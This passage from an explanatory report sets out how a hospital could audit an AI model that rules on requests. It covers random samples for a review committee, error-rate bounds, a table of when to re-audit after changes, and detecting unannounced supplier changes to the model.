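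The hospital should therefore also send the committee some requests that the trigger did not select. Six chosen at random each week would make 312 a year. If the committee agreed with the assistant on all of them, the upper bound on the error rate for unreferred requests would be about 1%. This sample, like the audit's, would probably miss the social workers' requests about threatened children. Staff and the people who make requests should also be able to challenge a verdict, since a social worker whose request is refused will often know that something has gone wrong.

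### When to audit again

Some changes require a completely new test, while others need only a new calculation. Chatrath and colleagues tie each result to exact versions of the system, the cases and the scoring method, so that an organisation can tell which parts of the old evidence still apply. The hospital could use a similar list:

| What changed | What the hospital can reuse | What it has to do |
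|---|---|---|
| The acceptable error rate | All the results | Compare the old bound with the new limit |
| The text | Old verdicts, to check for old faults | Test the new text on fresh random requests |
| The reader | The text and the committee's verdicts | Run the new reader on the old cases and some new ones |
| The law | Verdicts that the committee confirms | Have the committee decide some old files again, and write new separating cases |
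| The kinds of request | Verdicts on familiar kinds | Draw a new sample and write probes for the new kinds |
| The committee's members | Verdicts that the new members share | Have the new committee decide a sample of old files |

Small technical changes can matter as much as replacing the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives examples such as enabling a new tool, relaxing a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model. If the hospital rents its model, the supplier may make such a change without announcing it. Running the same twenty files every week would reveal some of these changes. A sudden rise in referrals may mean new kinds of request are arriving.

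Each clause the hospital adds after a referral also changes the text, and a full audit after every clause would take too much of the committee's time. The hospital could instead keep the committee's rulings in a separate list and revise and audit the guideline twice a year. A member of staff would decide whether a new request is close enough to an earlier one for the same ruling to apply.
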